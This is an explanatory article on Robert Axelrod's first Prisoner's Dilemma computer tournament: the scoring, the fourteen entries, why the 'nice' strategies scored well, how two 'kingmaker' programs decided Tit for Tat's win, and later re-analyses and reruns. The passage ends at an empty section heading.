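# Axelrod's First Prisoner's Dilemma Tournament and the Victory of Tit for Tat

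## The game, the rules and the scoring

In the late 1970s, Robert Axelrod, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, ran his first Prisoner's Dilemma tournament, a contest between computer programs. In this two-player game, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Every match lasted 200 moves, so each program could react to what the other had done. Axelrod received fourteen entries, most of them from people who had published on game theory. Tit for Tat, the simplest entry, won. It cooperates on the first move and then copies the other player's previous move. Anatol Rapoport, a peace researcher at the University of Toronto, submitted it. Axelrod reported the result in *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1980), which he offered as a "primer" on how to play the game well.

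### The game

Each player chooses to cooperate or to defect without knowing what the other will do. Axelrod used these payoffs, in points:

| Own choice | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

If the other player cooperates, defecting earns 5 points and cooperating earns 3. If the other player defects, defecting earns 1 point and cooperating earns none. Defecting therefore earns more whatever the other player does. The other player can reason the same way, and the two end up with 1 point each when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

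The exact payoffs matter less than how they compare. Axelrod (1984), in *The Evolution of Cooperation*, sets two conditions. First, lone defection must score highest, followed by joint cooperation, joint defection and lone cooperation, as in the table. Second, joint cooperation must score more than the average of the highest and lowest payoffs. Here joint cooperation scores 3 and that average is 2.5. If lone defection scored 7 instead of 5, two players could take turns exploiting each other and average 3.5 each, more than they would earn from steady cooperation.

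In the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, the same two players play this game many times. Defecting still earns more on the move itself, but the other player can now respond on later moves, so the simple argument for defecting no longer holds. If the opponent defects on all 200 moves, the best reply is to defect every time, which earns 200 points. If the opponent instead cooperates until the first defection and then always defects, defecting on move 1 earns 5 points and then at most 1 per move, for a maximum of 204, while cooperating throughout earns 600. The best first move therefore depends on the opponent's strategy, which the player doesn't yet know.

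Axelrod proves that in games without a fixed end, no strategy is best against every opponent if future payoffs count for enough. A tournament can therefore only find the best program for the field, the set of programs it happens to meet. In chess, a player can safely plan for the most damaging reply because the two players' interests are completely opposed. A player who plans that way in the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma expects defection, defects first, and is then punished for it.

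### Where the idea came from

In *How to Promote Cooperation*, a short 1992 note, Axelrod traced his interest in game theory to the risk of nuclear war. An arms race has roughly the structure shown in the table above. Each side builds weapons for fear of falling behind, though both would be better off if both slowed down.

The tournament format also came from Axelrod's interest in game-playing programs. In high school he read about a checkers program by Arthur Samuel that improved its own play until it could beat Samuel. He later followed computer chess, including the tournaments for chess programs that began in 1970. Axelrod (2014), in *How Political Science Can Enrich Other Disciplines*, recalls that chess had led him to expect a complex program to win.

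Axelrod wanted advice on how to play the game, and the literature had little of it. Psychologists had published hundreds of articles on the game, but nearly all their subjects were seeing it for the first time. Axelrod estimated that work on experienced political and economic leaders covered no more than a few dozen choices. Theorists mostly studied versions of the game altered in ways that removed the dilemma, such as by adding a tax on defection. Several authors had proposed strategies based on quite different ideas, including deterrence and reciprocity, but no one could tell which would do best.

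Axelrod first had a person play against a program. He recalls in his memoir, *A Passion for Cooperation* (2023), that the person was James March, an eminent social scientist who knew the iterated game but not the program's strategy. After a few moves, March was delighted to be ahead of the computer, but he had not noticed that both were scoring badly. Axelrod decided that both sides needed carefully designed strategies that covered every contingency, so he programmed some of the published ones and had them play each other.

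This was presumably the preliminary tournament that the 1984 book mentions. Tit for Tat came second to Look Ahead, a program that borrowed techniques from computer chess, and won a variant of the tournament. Axelrod sent a description of this trial to the people he invited, so most of them knew that Tit for Tat was strong. Experiments had also shown that it drew a good deal of cooperation from human players. Many entrants took its principle and tried to improve on it, so the fourteen entries were not all independent ideas about how to play. The result is also more surprising because these entrants knew what they had to beat.

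### The date

The article appeared in March 1980, but the tournament is harder to date. *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) puts the invitation in 1979. (This is Amnon Rapoport, not the Anatol Rapoport who entered Tit for Tat.) A 1979 invitation is hard to reconcile with a comment in the surviving code for Tit for Tat, "TYPED BY AX 3/27/79 (SAME AS ROUND ONE TIT FOR TAT)", which is reprinted in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (Knight, Campbell and colleagues, 2025).

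The code belongs to the second, larger tournament. *TourExec-Doc* (Axelrod 1996), the notes that accompany the file, describes its contents as the 63 rules of the second round, and the code of the first round is lost. Another second-round entry carries the same date with a different typist's initials, so a mistake in the date is unlikely. By 27 March 1979, the first round was over and Axelrod had circulated its results, called for new entries and received at least some of them. He would have had to work very quickly to fit all of that and the original invitation into the first twelve weeks of 1979, so 1978 is a better guess for the first tournament, though no surviving document settles it.

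### Format and scoring

The tournament was a round robin. Each entry played every other entry, a copy of itself, and Random, a fifteenth program that Axelrod added, which cooperates or defects with equal probability. The entrants knew this in advance, and they knew that each match would last exactly 200 moves.

Fifteen programs make 105 different pairs. Each program also played a copy of itself, which brings the total to 120 matches, or 24,000 moves. Axelrod ran the whole round robin five times to get steadier estimates, which gives the 120,000 moves he reports and, because both players choose on each move, 240,000 choices. The repetition only mattered when at least one program had a random element, because two programs without one would have played the same match five times.

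Random is an unusual opponent because its moves don't depend on what the other player does. Always defecting against it earns 5 points about half the time and 1 point the rest, or about 600 over a match, while always cooperating earns about 300. Entrants therefore had some reason to write a program that could recognise an unresponsive player and exploit it. Tit for Tat could not do this. It scored 441 against Random, and Axelrod counts its generosity to Random as a known weakness.

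A program's final score was its average number of points per match, counting the matches against Random and against its own copy. In a match, two players get 600 points each if both cooperate on every move and 200 each if neither ever cooperates. A match score can range from 0 to 1,000, and those in the published table range from 102 to 704. Tit for Tat's fifteen match scores add up to 7,568 points, or 504.5 per match, which Axelrod gives as 504.

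Winning matches counted for nothing, and Tit for Tat could not have won one. When both players make the same choice they get the same points, and when they differ the defector gets 5 more, so the final gap is five times the difference in their number of defections. Tit for Tat defects only on the move after the other player has defected, so it can never defect more often than its opponent. It finishes level, or exactly 5 points behind if the other player defects on move 200. The published scores fit this. Against Random, it averaged 441 points to 442 over five runs, which is what one 5-point loss and four ties would produce.

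Rapoport and colleagues find this an odd way to pick a winner. They point out that football leagues do not rank teams by goals alone and that chess players get no credit for the pieces they capture. When they ranked the same programs by matches won, Tit for Tat came last. They are right that the choice of criterion decides the result, but counting wins would have changed the game. As just explained, a program that defects on every move can never lose a match. If only wins counted, programs would gain nothing from mutual cooperation, and there would be no dilemma to study. March was in effect playing that other game when he was pleased to be ahead in a match that was going badly for both sides.

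### The last move

Players who know that a match lasts 200 moves also know that nobody can retaliate after the last one, so defecting on that move scores more than cooperating, just as it does in a single game. If both players will defect on move 200 whatever happens, cooperating on move 199 gains them nothing either, and the same is true of move 198 and every move before it. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa set out this argument in *Games and Decisions* (1957), the book from which Axelrod learned game theory. The argument implies that two rational players who know the length of the match will defect 200 times and score 200 points each.

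Axelrod accepted the logic but doubted that people play that way. He writes that he would not expect a real opponent to reason backwards through 200 moves, or to think that Axelrod would. He would at least try cooperating at the start to see whether it led anywhere.

The entry by Nicolaus Tideman and Paula Chieruzzi, which finished second, took the backward argument two steps and no further. Its match with Tit for Tat is simple enough to score by hand:

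| Moves | Tideman and Chieruzzi | Tit for Tat | Running score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–198 | cooperates | cooperates | 594–594 |
| 199 | defects | cooperates | 599–594 |
| 200 | defects | defects | 600–595 |

Tideman and Chieruzzi's program won the match but scored 600, the same as if it had cooperated to the end. Its first defection gained 2 points, which it lost on the next move when Tit for Tat defected in reply. Defecting only on move 200 would have earned 602. In general, a player who cooperates with Tit for Tat and then defects on the last *k* moves scores 604 − 2*k*. Starting to defect one move earlier therefore lowers the score by 2, and a player who follows the argument all the way back to move 1 scores 204.

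Defecting on the last two moves makes sense against an opponent who plans to defect only on move 200, because it earns 600 points, compared with 598 for defecting only on the last move. But the opponent may also defect on the last two moves. When the Tideman and Chieruzzi program played its own copy, both sides did this and scored 596. These differences are small, and Axelrod found that differences in end-game tactics explained little of the variation in scores. Even so, he stopped telling entrants how long the matches would be for the second tournament.

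## The fourteen entries and why the first to defect scored low

Sixteen people wrote the fourteen entries, two of which had joint authors. They worked in the United States, Canada and Switzerland, and those with faculty posts were in psychology, economics, political science, mathematics and sociology. James Graaskamp was an undergraduate, and a graduate student whose name Axelrod withheld wrote the entry that finished fourteenth. The table gives each program's average score per match and a one-line summary of its rule, based on the appendix to Axelrod's 1980 article.

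| Rank | Author | Discipline | Score | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anatol Rapoport | Psychology | 504 | Tit for Tat |
| 2 | Nicolaus Tideman and Paula Chieruzzi | Economics | 500 | Tit for Tat with growing punishments and occasional fresh starts; defects on the last two moves |
| 3 | Rudy Nydegger | Psychology | 486 | Tit for Tat for three moves, then a choice looked up from the last three moves |
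| 4 | Bernard Grofman | Political science | 482 | Cooperates, but only 2 times in 7 after a move on which the players differed |
| 5 | Martin Shubik | Economics | 481 | Punishes the first defection with one defection, the next with two, and so on |
| 6 | William Stein and Amnon Rapoport | Mathematics, psychology | 478 | Tit for Tat after four cooperative moves, with a regular test for a random opponent; defects on the last two moves |
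| 7 | James Friedman | Economics | 473 | Cooperates until the other player defects, then always defects |
| 8 | Morton Davis | Mathematics | 472 | Cooperates for ten moves, then follows Friedman's rule |
| 9 | James Graaskamp | None (undergraduate) | 401 | Tit for Tat for 50 moves, defects on move 51, then defects now and then against most opponents |
| 10 | Leslie Downing | Psychology | 391 | Estimates how the other player responds and makes the most profitable choice |
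| 11 | Scott Feld | Sociology | 328 | Tit for Tat, but cooperates less and less often after cooperation, down to half the time |
| 12 | Johann Joss | Mathematics | 304 | Tit for Tat, but defects 10 per cent of the time after cooperation |
| 13 | Gordon Tullock | Economics | 301 | Cooperates for 11 moves, then slightly less often than the other player |
| 14 | Name withheld | None (graduate student) | 282 | Cooperates with a probability that starts at 30 per cent and changes every ten moves |
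| 15 | Random | None | 276 | Cooperates or defects with equal probability |

Amnon Rapoport, who came sixth with Stein, also co-wrote the re-analysis by Rapoport and colleagues. *Overview of past Tournaments*, part of the documentation for the open-source strategy library Axelrod-Python, wrongly credits the sixth-place entry to Stein and Anatol Rapoport, though the library's code credits Amnon correctly.

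Axelrod found that neither the author's discipline nor the program's length explained how well a program scored. Hofstadter (1983) reports in *The Prisoner's Dilemma, Computer Tournaments and the Evolution of Cooperation* that the programs were 4 to 77 lines long. Tit for Tat was the shortest, and the unnamed student's program, which finished last of the fourteen entries, was the longest. But Joss's program had only 5 lines and came twelfth, while Stein and Rapoport's had 50 and came sixth.

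### How some of the programs worked

Axelrod calls the programs other than Tit for Tat by their authors' names. The original code is lost, so his short descriptions are the main evidence of how they played. The Axelrod-Python library contains a modern version of each program and notes where its programmers had to guess. For instance, Axelrod does not say how quickly Feld's probability of cooperating declines, so the library makes it fall at a constant rate over the 200 moves.

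Tideman and Chieruzzi starts out as Tit for Tat. After the opponent's second run of defections it adds an extra defection to its punishment, and it adds one more after each further run. On its own, this would produce longer and longer stretches of mutual defection. The program therefore sometimes gives the opponent a "fresh start", which means that it cooperates twice and then plays as if the match had just begun. It does this only if all of these conditions hold:

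- The opponent is at least 10 points behind.
- The opponent has not just begun a run of defections.
- At least 20 moves have passed since the last fresh start.
- At least 10 moves remain.
- The number of defections is at least three standard deviations away from what coin tosses would produce.

A ten-point lead means the program has defected two more times than its opponent, so it offers a fresh start only when it is ahead. The last condition prevents a fresh start with an opponent that looks like Random. After 100 moves, the opponent must have defected at most 35 times or at least 65 times. Tideman and Chieruzzi scored 573 against Random, where Tit for Tat scored 441.

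Nydegger's program uses the last three moves to choose its next one. It gives each past move a number: 0 if both players cooperated, 1 if only the program defected, 2 if only the opponent did, and 3 if both did. It multiplies the three numbers by 16, 4 and 1 and adds them up, so every possible history has its own total from 0 to 63. The program defects on 19 of these totals. Three mutual defections in a row give 63, which is not one of the 19, so the program then cooperates, giving the opponent a chance to do the same. Nydegger had designed the rule for laboratory experiments, to act as a partner who seemed trustworthy but not gullible.

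Friedman cooperates until the opponent defects once, and then defects for the rest of the match. No rule punishes a first defection more heavily, so a player who knew the rule would have a strong reason to cooperate until the last move. The programs in the tournament had no information about it, and once they had defected they had nothing to gain by cooperating again. Joss and Friedman scored only 213 each in their match. Against Random, however, Friedman scored 598 through constant defection.

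Tullock's program cooperates for 11 moves and then cooperates 10 per cent less often than its opponent did over the previous ten. Against a player that always cooperated, this would steadily earn slightly more points than full cooperation. But Tit for Tat copies its opponent's moves, so when Tullock's program drops to 90 per cent cooperation, Tit for Tat does too. Tullock's program then drops to about 80 per cent, and the decline continues until both are defecting. Their match ended 284 to 279. Axelrod had invited Tullock to turn an idea from an earlier paper into a program, and Tullock did so out of scientific interest, not expecting it to win.

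The unnamed student's program adjusted its probability of cooperating every ten moves to respond to the kind of opponent it faced, but the probability often stayed between 30 and 70 per cent, and many opponents could not tell the program from Random. This lowered its score because several entrants had prepared for Random. Stein and Rapoport's program, which tested for random play every 15 moves, beat it 480 points to 149.

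At least two of Axelrod's descriptions do not fit the published scores. Suppose that Nydegger and its opponent have cooperated for most of a match and the opponent then defects once. The total is 2 if the latest move is weighted 1, or 32 if it is weighted 16. Neither is among the 19 totals that trigger defection, so Nydegger should cooperate on the next move. Yet it lost 595 to 600 to Tideman and Chieruzzi, which defects on moves 199 and 200. That score fits Nydegger defecting on move 200, whereas cooperating would have made it 594 to 604. Counting the opponent's defection as 1 and Nydegger's own as 2 would remove the conflict, so Axelrod may have swapped the two numbers.

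The description of Grofman has a similar problem. As described, the program always cooperates after a mutual defection, so two mutual defections could never occur in a row, and Grofman and its opponent would together score at least 700 over 200 moves. Grofman and Joss together scored 473. The real program probably kept defecting after a mutual defection. That version would earn about 514 against Random, close to the published 507, while the rule Axelrod describes would earn about 407.

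### The gap between the nice entries and the rest

The top eight entries were the only nice ones, meaning that they were never the first to defect. They averaged between 472 and 504 points, while the best of the rest, Graaskamp, averaged 401. The 71-point gap between eighth and ninth place is more than twice the gap between first and eighth.

Axelrod had to relax the definition of "nice" slightly to get such a clean split. The programs by Tideman and Chieruzzi and by Stein and Rapoport both defect on the last two moves, so he counted a program as nice if it did not defect first before move 199. Under the strict definition, the programs in second and sixth place would not be nice. The relaxed definition is still sensible, because a defection on move 199 leaves only one move for any reaction. The nice entries scored between 594 and 602 with one another whether or not they defected at the end.

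Averaging the published match scores by group, with Random among the other seven programs and matches between copies included, gives these results:

| | Against the eight nice entries | Against the other seven programs |
|---|---|---|
| Nice entries | 599 | 354 |
| Other seven programs | 293 | 364 |

Against programs that defected first, the nice entries scored 10 points lower than the rest did, although a few lopsided matches account for the gap, such as Feld's 704 points against Downing. The nice entries' whole lead came from their matches with one another.

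The number of nice entries mattered because each one scored about 600 points a match against the others and its own copy, which made up eight of its fifteen matches. If Tit for Tat had been the only nice entry, facing its own copy and the seven programs that were not nice, it would have averaged 422 on the published scores. Downing would have won with 458, and Graaskamp would have come second with about 450. Axelrod also writes that there were enough nice rules to raise one another's averages substantially.

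The split seems solid. Axelrod-Python's *Running Axelrod's First Tournament* repeats the contest with the rebuilt programs and reports the rankings from three runs with different random numbers. The same eight entries take the top eight places each time, but their order changes, and Tit for Tat usually does not win. The rebuilt Grofman wins one of the three runs, but it follows the description that does not match the original scores, so its success is weak evidence about the program that Grofman submitted.

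### How one defection spread

Joss, a mathematician in Zurich, made one small change to Tit for Tat. Like Tit for Tat, his program always defects after the opponent defects, but it also defects 10 per cent of the time after the opponent cooperates. If the opponent did not retaliate, each of these defections would earn his program 5 points instead of 3.

Axelrod printed one of the games between Joss and Tit for Tat move by move. It had three phases:

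| Moves | Play | Tit for Tat | Joss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | Both cooperate | 15 | 15 |
| 6–24 | They take turns defecting, starting with Joss | 45 | 50 |
| 25–200 | Both defect | 176 | 176 |
| Total | | 236 | 241 |

On move 6, Joss made one of its random defections. Tit for Tat copied it on move 7, while Joss went back to cooperating because Tit for Tat had cooperated on move 6. On move 8 each program again copied what the other had just done, so Joss defected and Tit for Tat cooperated. This pattern, which Axelrod calls an echo, continued for 19 moves, with Joss defecting on even-numbered moves and Tit for Tat on odd-numbered moves.

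On move 25, it was Tit for Tat's turn to defect and Joss's turn to cooperate, but Joss made another random defection, so both defected at once. Since each always defects after the other defects, both defected on all 175 remaining moves.

Most of the lost points came after the second random defection. While the two programs took turns defecting, they averaged 2.5 points each per move, half a point less than from mutual cooperation. Over those 19 moves, Joss lost 7 points and Tit for Tat lost 12. Mutual defection earns each program 1 point per move instead of 3, so each lost 352 points over the remaining 176 moves. A random defection can turn cooperation into an echo, or an echo into mutual defection, and neither program can reverse the change.

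The printed game was fairly typical. Joss has a 10 per cent chance of defecting after each cooperative move, so on average its first echo starts around move 11 and the collapse follows about 19 moves later. Over the two programs' five games, Joss averaged 230 points and Tit for Tat 225.

Joss could have stopped the echo by cooperating on move 8 in spite of Tit for Tat's defection on move 7. Tit for Tat would have cooperated on move 8 too, because Joss had cooperated on move 7. Each player would then have lost only 1 point, scoring 5 instead of 6 over moves 6 and 7. Axelrod concludes that the entrants had not looked far enough ahead. They saw that a defection gains points at once, and many of them saw that the opponent might retaliate, but they missed that their own program would then retaliate in turn and prolong a fight it had started.

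Joss beat Tit for Tat by 5 points in their match, but it averaged 304 over the tournament, compared with 504 for Tit for Tat. Hofstadter explains that Joss suffered more from the same breakdown in cooperation because it tried unprovoked defections on one opponent after another, while Tit for Tat never defected first. The published scores support this explanation. Joss averaged 262 points against the eight nice entries, compared with 599 for Tit for Tat, and those matches account for about 90 per cent of the difference between their totals. Joss also scored only 224 against its own copy, because both sides were making random defections.

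The opponent's rule also affected how much an echo lowered the scores. Joss earned more than 300 points from only one nice entry, Nydegger. Joss scored 409 in that match and Nydegger scored 374, far more than the 225 that Tit for Tat scored against Joss. This is probably because Nydegger cooperates after three mutual defections in a row, so it does not get stuck in mutual defection.

Sneaking in defections looked like a success when judged by single matches. Rapoport and colleagues point out that Feld, which came eleventh on points, came first in matches won. It outscored 12 of its 14 opponents and tied with the other two, and Joss has the same record in the published scores. Rapoport and colleagues suspect that most entrants were trying to win each match rather than to collect points. That is plausible for Joss, Feld and Tullock, which were designed to defect slightly more often than their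 opponents, but harder to believe of the eight nice entries, which passed up every chance to take the lead before move 199.

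## Why Tit for Tat finished first among the nice entries

The eight nice entries scored almost the same in matches with one another and their own copies, totaling between 4,789 and 4,794 points. Their final order therefore depended on their matches with the other seven programs, mostly Downing and Graaskamp. Axelrod calls such a program a "kingmaker", meaning one that scores poorly itself but largely determines the order of the top entries.

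Adding up the published match scores gives these totals:

| Entry | Eight nice entries | Downing | Graaskamp | Other five | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for Tat | 4,790 | 597 | 597 | 1,584 | 7,568 |
| Tideman and Chieruzzi | 4,793 | 601 | 310 | 1,803 | 7,507 |
| Nydegger | 4,790 | 158 | 433 | 1,907 | 7,288 |
| Grofman | 4,789 | 309 | 376 | 1,754 | 7,228 |
| Shubik | 4,790 | 271 | 348 | 1,802 | 7,211 |
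| Stein and Rapoport | 4,794 | 200 | 319 | 1,853 | 7,166 |
| Friedman | 4,790 | 207 | 307 | 1,798 | 7,102 |
| Davis | 4,790 | 194 | 307 | 1,786 | 7,077 |

Tit for Tat was the only entry that did well against both kingmakers. Against the remaining five programs, its total was the lowest of the eight nice entries, mainly because it did not exploit Random or the unnamed student's program.

### Downing

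Leslie Downing's program was based on a theory about how people play the game in laboratory experiments. It keeps running estimates of *p*, the chance that the opponent cooperates after Downing cooperates, and *q*, the chance that the opponent cooperates after Downing defects. Steady cooperation should earn 3*p* points per move, and steady defection 5*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + 4*q*. The program picks whichever is higher, though for some estimates it alternates between the two.

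Both estimates start at one half. Cooperation then promises 1.5 points and defection 3, so the program defects on move 1. On move 2 it has not yet seen a reply to any of its own moves, so it defects again. What happened next depended on the opponent. The moves below are a reconstruction from Axelrod's description, not a surviving record:

| Move | Downing | Tit for Tat | Downing | Friedman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
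| 1 | defects | cooperates | defects | cooperates |
| 2 | defects | defects | defects | defects |
| 3 | cooperates | defects | cooperates | defects |
| 4 | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates | defects |
| 5–200 | cooperates | cooperates | defects | defects |
| Score | 597 | 597 | 202 | 207 |

In both matches, the opponent's defection on move 2 lowers *q* to zero. The expected payoff is now 1 point for defecting and still 1.5 for cooperating, so Downing tries cooperating. Tit for Tat cooperates in return on move 4, which raises *p* to 1, and the two cooperate for the rest of the match. Friedman never cooperates again after a defection, so *p* falls to zero and Downing goes back to defecting. The reconstructed scores match the published ones exactly, as do those for Downing's matches with Tideman and Chieruzzi (591 to 601) and with its own copy (202 each).

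The entries by Davis and by Stein and Rapoport did badly for a different reason. Davis always cooperated for the first ten moves, and Stein and Rapoport for the first four. Downing was defecting at the time, so *q* rose to 1 and defection looked very profitable. By the time these programs began to retaliate, Downing had recorded a run of successful defections, and the players never established cooperation.

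Nydegger's score of 158 was the lowest of all. It fits a match in which Downing cooperated only on moves 3 and 4. Nydegger cooperated on move 1 and then on every fourth move from move 6, and scored nothing each time. Nydegger's formula produces this pattern if Axelrod swapped two of its numbers, as the match with Tideman and Chieruzzi also suggests. With the numbers as printed, Nydegger would have cooperated on at least two moves in three against constant defection and scored much less.

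Downing came tenth because its starting estimates were too pessimistic. Axelrod found that with more optimistic ones it would have won.

### Graaskamp

Graaskamp's program plays Tit for Tat for 50 moves, defects on move 51, and plays Tit for Tat for five more moves. It then checks what kind of opponent it is facing. Axelrod's description, which Axelrod-Python reprints, gives three possible outcomes:

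- If the opponent looks random, the program defects for the rest of the match.
- If the opponent looks like Tit for Tat, Graaskamp's own program or Analogy, an entry from the preliminary tournament, it plays Tit for Tat.
- Against anyone else, it defects once every 5 to 15 moves, in the hope that the opponent will not notice.

Graaskamp's program defects against Tit for Tat on move 51, and the two then take turns defecting through move 56. Each earns 15 points over these six moves instead of the 18 it would get from mutual cooperation. The published score is 597 each, 3 points short of the 600 for cooperating throughout. This implies that the echo stopped after move 56, when Graaskamp's program cooperated instead of copying Tit for Tat's last defection. If it had kept copying, the echo would have lasted until move 200 and both would have scored 525.

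Graaskamp's match against its own copy supports this reading. Both players defect on move 51 and then repeat each other's defections through move 56. These six mutual defections lower each side's score by 12 points, from 600 to 588, which matches the published score.

None of the other nice entries got this treatment, and they averaged 343 points against Graaskamp. Even Tideman and Chieruzzi, which starts out as Tit for Tat, scored only 310. It adds extra punishment after the second run of defections, which comes on move 53 in the echo, so it would have departed from Tit for Tat on move 55, just before Graaskamp's check.

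Tit for Tat's result against Downing came from how it played, but its result against Graaskamp also depended on its reputation. Graaskamp presumably wrote a test for Tit for Tat because it had done well in the preliminary tournament. If his program had recognised Tit for Tat but let the echo continue, Tit for Tat would have lost 72 points and finished 11 behind Tideman and Chieruzzi.

### The ranking without the kingmakers

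Tit for Tat finished 61 points ahead of Tideman and Chieruzzi over fifteen matches. It scored 287 more points against Graaskamp than they did, so Tideman and Chieruzzi were 226 points ahead over the other fourteen matches. Most of that lead came from their matches against Random and the unnamed student's program.

The published table also shows who would have won without one or both kingmakers. Removing an entry leaves all the other match scores as they were, so the new averages take only subtraction and division:

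| Entry | Without Graaskamp | Without Downing | Without both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for Tat | 497.9 | 497.9 | 490.3 |
| Tideman and Chieruzzi | 514.1 | 493.3 | 507.4 |
| Nydegger | 489.6 | 509.3 | 515.2 |
| Grofman | 489.4 | 494.2 | 503.3 |
| Shubik | 490.2 | 495.7 | 507.1 |
| Stein and Rapoport | 489.1 | 497.6 | 511.3 |
| Friedman | 485.4 | 492.5 | 506.8 |
| Davis | 483.6 | 491.6 | 505.8 |

Tit for Tat's win depended on the presence of two opponents, Graaskamp and Downing. If Graaskamp had been removed, the entry by Tideman and Chieruzzi would have won. If Downing had been removed, Nydegger would have won, because it would have avoided the match that hurt it most. With both removed, Nydegger would still have won, and Tit for Tat would have come last of the eight nice entries. Removing any one of the other twelve programs would have left Tit for Tat in first place.

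Rapoport and colleagues object that an effective strategy should not owe its success to matches between other players. Those matches affect a program's rank but not its score. Tit for Tat would have scored 504 regardless of how Tideman and Chieruzzi did against Graaskamp, but it finished first only because they did badly in that match.

### Different payoffs

Mutual defection earned each player 1 point in Axelrod's tournament. If it had earned 2 and every program had made the same moves, Tideman and Chieruzzi's program would have finished ahead of Tit for Tat, and the game would still have been a Prisoner's Dilemma. Tideman and Chieruzzi's program would have gained about 145 points in its match with Graaskamp's program, which contained about that many mutual defections. Tit for Tat's match with Graaskamp's program contained none. The published scores do not give the exact number of mutual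 defections in every match, but they narrow it down enough to establish this ranking.

Downing would probably have played differently too. After two moves against Tit for Tat, it would have calculated an expected 2 points from defecting and 1.5 from cooperating. If it used the new payoffs in its calculation, it would have defected to the end, and Tit for Tat would have scored 398 instead of 597.

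Rapoport and colleagues conjecture that Tit for Tat might not win if the payoffs were more extreme. In earlier experiments with seven versions of the game, Anatol Rapoport and Albert Chammah found that people's rate of cooperation ranged from 26.8 to 77.4 per cent. It was lowest when the payoffs were 50 for lone defection, 1 for mutual cooperation, −1 for mutual defection and −50 for lone cooperation. Rapoport and colleagues suggest raising the 50 to 200 and lowering the −50 to −200.

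Tit for Tat could not have won with the original programs, because Friedman's program would have outscored it. Tit for Tat never exploits an opponent more often than the opponent exploits it, so it could have earned at most 1 point per move, or 3,000 over the tournament. Friedman's program defected 98 more times than Random in their match, which would have been worth about 19,500 points, and it could have lost no more than 399 points in each of its other matches.

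These payoffs reward exploiting Random above everything else, so we can learn little from them about how to treat an opponent that responds. The change from 1 to 2 is a bigger problem for Tit for Tat because it is so small. Rapoport and colleagues also cite a long series of simulations by Tobias Kretz in which the winning strategy varied with the payoffs.

### Different formats and criteria

To test the format, Rapoport and colleagues reused the published scores in a two-stage tournament. They divided the fifteen programs into three groups of five, sent the top scorer of each group to a final, and repeated this for all 756,756 possible divisions. Tit for Tat reached the final most often, in 42.1 per cent of cases, but won only 11.0 per cent of the tournaments. Tideman and Chieruzzi's program won 30.0 per cent, and Stein and Rapoport's program rose from sixth place to second with 24.8 per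 cent.

The format clearly changes the winner, but the finals mostly measure how programs play the last two moves, because nearly all the finalists were nice and cooperated until then. By the published scores, Tideman and Chieruzzi win a final against Tit for Tat and Shubik with 1,796 points to 1,795 for each of the others, because their program defects on moves 199 and 200.

Rapoport and colleagues also ran a tournament of the eight nice entries alone. Stein and Rapoport won and Tideman and Chieruzzi came second, but all eight scores were within 5 points of each other. Such a contest rewards good end-game tactics and cannot show how well a program handles an opponent that defects early.

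Ranking the entries by matches won has a larger effect and puts Tit for Tat last. Rapoport and colleagues found almost no correlation (−0.10) between this ranking and the ranking by points. In a 2004 tournament with 223 programs, they found that programs that won more matches tended to score fewer points (a correlation of −0.45).

Behr (1981), in *Nice Guys Finish Last—Sometimes*, re-analysed the results by number of victories and by average winning margin. The most successful programs on those measures usually cooperated until provoked but sometimes took advantage of a cooperative opponent.

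Rapoport and colleagues credit Joss with 10 wins and Feld with 12. A recount of their printed table gives 12 for Joss and 10 for Feld, because the table has copying errors in two of Feld's matches. Benítez López (2018), in *Dilema del Prisionero*, counts 12 for each from Axelrod's own table.

Benítez López ranks the entries as a football league, with two points for a win and one for a draw. Feld and Joss lead with 27 points, the Tideman and Chieruzzi entry has 24, and Tit for Tat has 8. He finds Tideman and Chieruzzi's entry more balanced, since it won 11 matches and almost equalled Tit for Tat's score in the original tournament, and he doubts that Tit for Tat should count as the winner.

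The obvious objection to counting wins is that the rules told entrants to collect as many points as possible, as Rapoport and colleagues themselves report. Axelrod also thinks counting wins encourages poor play. He had students play the game for several dozen moves and told them to treat each point as a dollar and ignore the other player's score. But sooner or later one student would defect to get ahead, the other would defect to catch up, and both would end up with less.

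He suggests asking instead whether another program could have done better against the same opponent. By that standard, Tit for Tat's 597 against Graaskamp was the best result of any program. Its 441 against Random was poor, since Downing scored 604 against Random.

This reply counters the objection about wins, but Tit for Tat's first place still depended on the kingmakers and the payoffs. Axelrod wrote that a single tournament could not be definitive, so he held a second one.

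### Attempts to rerun the tournament

Tit for Tat usually fails to win Axelrod-Python's version of the tournament. Axelrod-Python's developers suggest that their programs may differ from the lost originals, or that Axelrod's five repetitions may have been too few to even out chance.

Chance could certainly have affected the result. Tit for Tat should average about 449 points against Random, but it scored 441. Several other matches also had a random element, and Tit for Tat's lead of 61 points over the whole tournament is not large by comparison.

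A larger rerun removes most of the luck. Un peu de math's *Not reproducing Axelrod's first tournament* (2019), a blog post based on the same library, reports 500 repetitions. Grofman came first and Tit for Tat eighth, and only three programs kept their original rank, but the nice entries still took the top eight places. The post also describes a simulated population in which programs with above-average scores become more common. All eight nice entries survived, and the rate of cooperation approached 100 per cent.

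With so many repetitions, chance cannot explain why Tit for Tat came eighth, but differences between the programs can. At least three of the rebuilt programs are doubtful:

- **Graaskamp:** In the library's code, the program recognises Tit for Tat but keeps copying its moves. The echo therefore never ends and each side scores 525, not the published 597. In the original table, this change alone would have cost Tit for Tat first place.
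- **Nydegger:** The rebuilt program cooperated on 99.6 per cent of its moves in the 2019 run. The original's score against Downing implies that it cooperated on only about a quarter of its moves in that match.
- **Grofman:** The version that won in 2019 cooperates twice and then copies its opponent for five moves. Axelrod's description of the first-round entry has no such opening, and the library's current version leaves it out.

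Benítez López argues that Axelrod's descriptions are too incomplete for anyone to recode the programs from them. This is true of several programs, but not of Tit for Tat or Friedman, whose rules each fit in a sentence. Knight and colleagues avoided this problem with the second tournament because its code survives.

The reruns suggest that Tit for Tat's lead over the other nice entries was fragile, but they do not show that Axelrod's published result was wrong. A better reconstruction would correct the Graaskamp and Nydegger entries to fit the published scores, but its programmers would still have to guess at parts of others, such as Feld and the unnamed student's program.

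## Axelrod's lessons and how they fared in later tournaments

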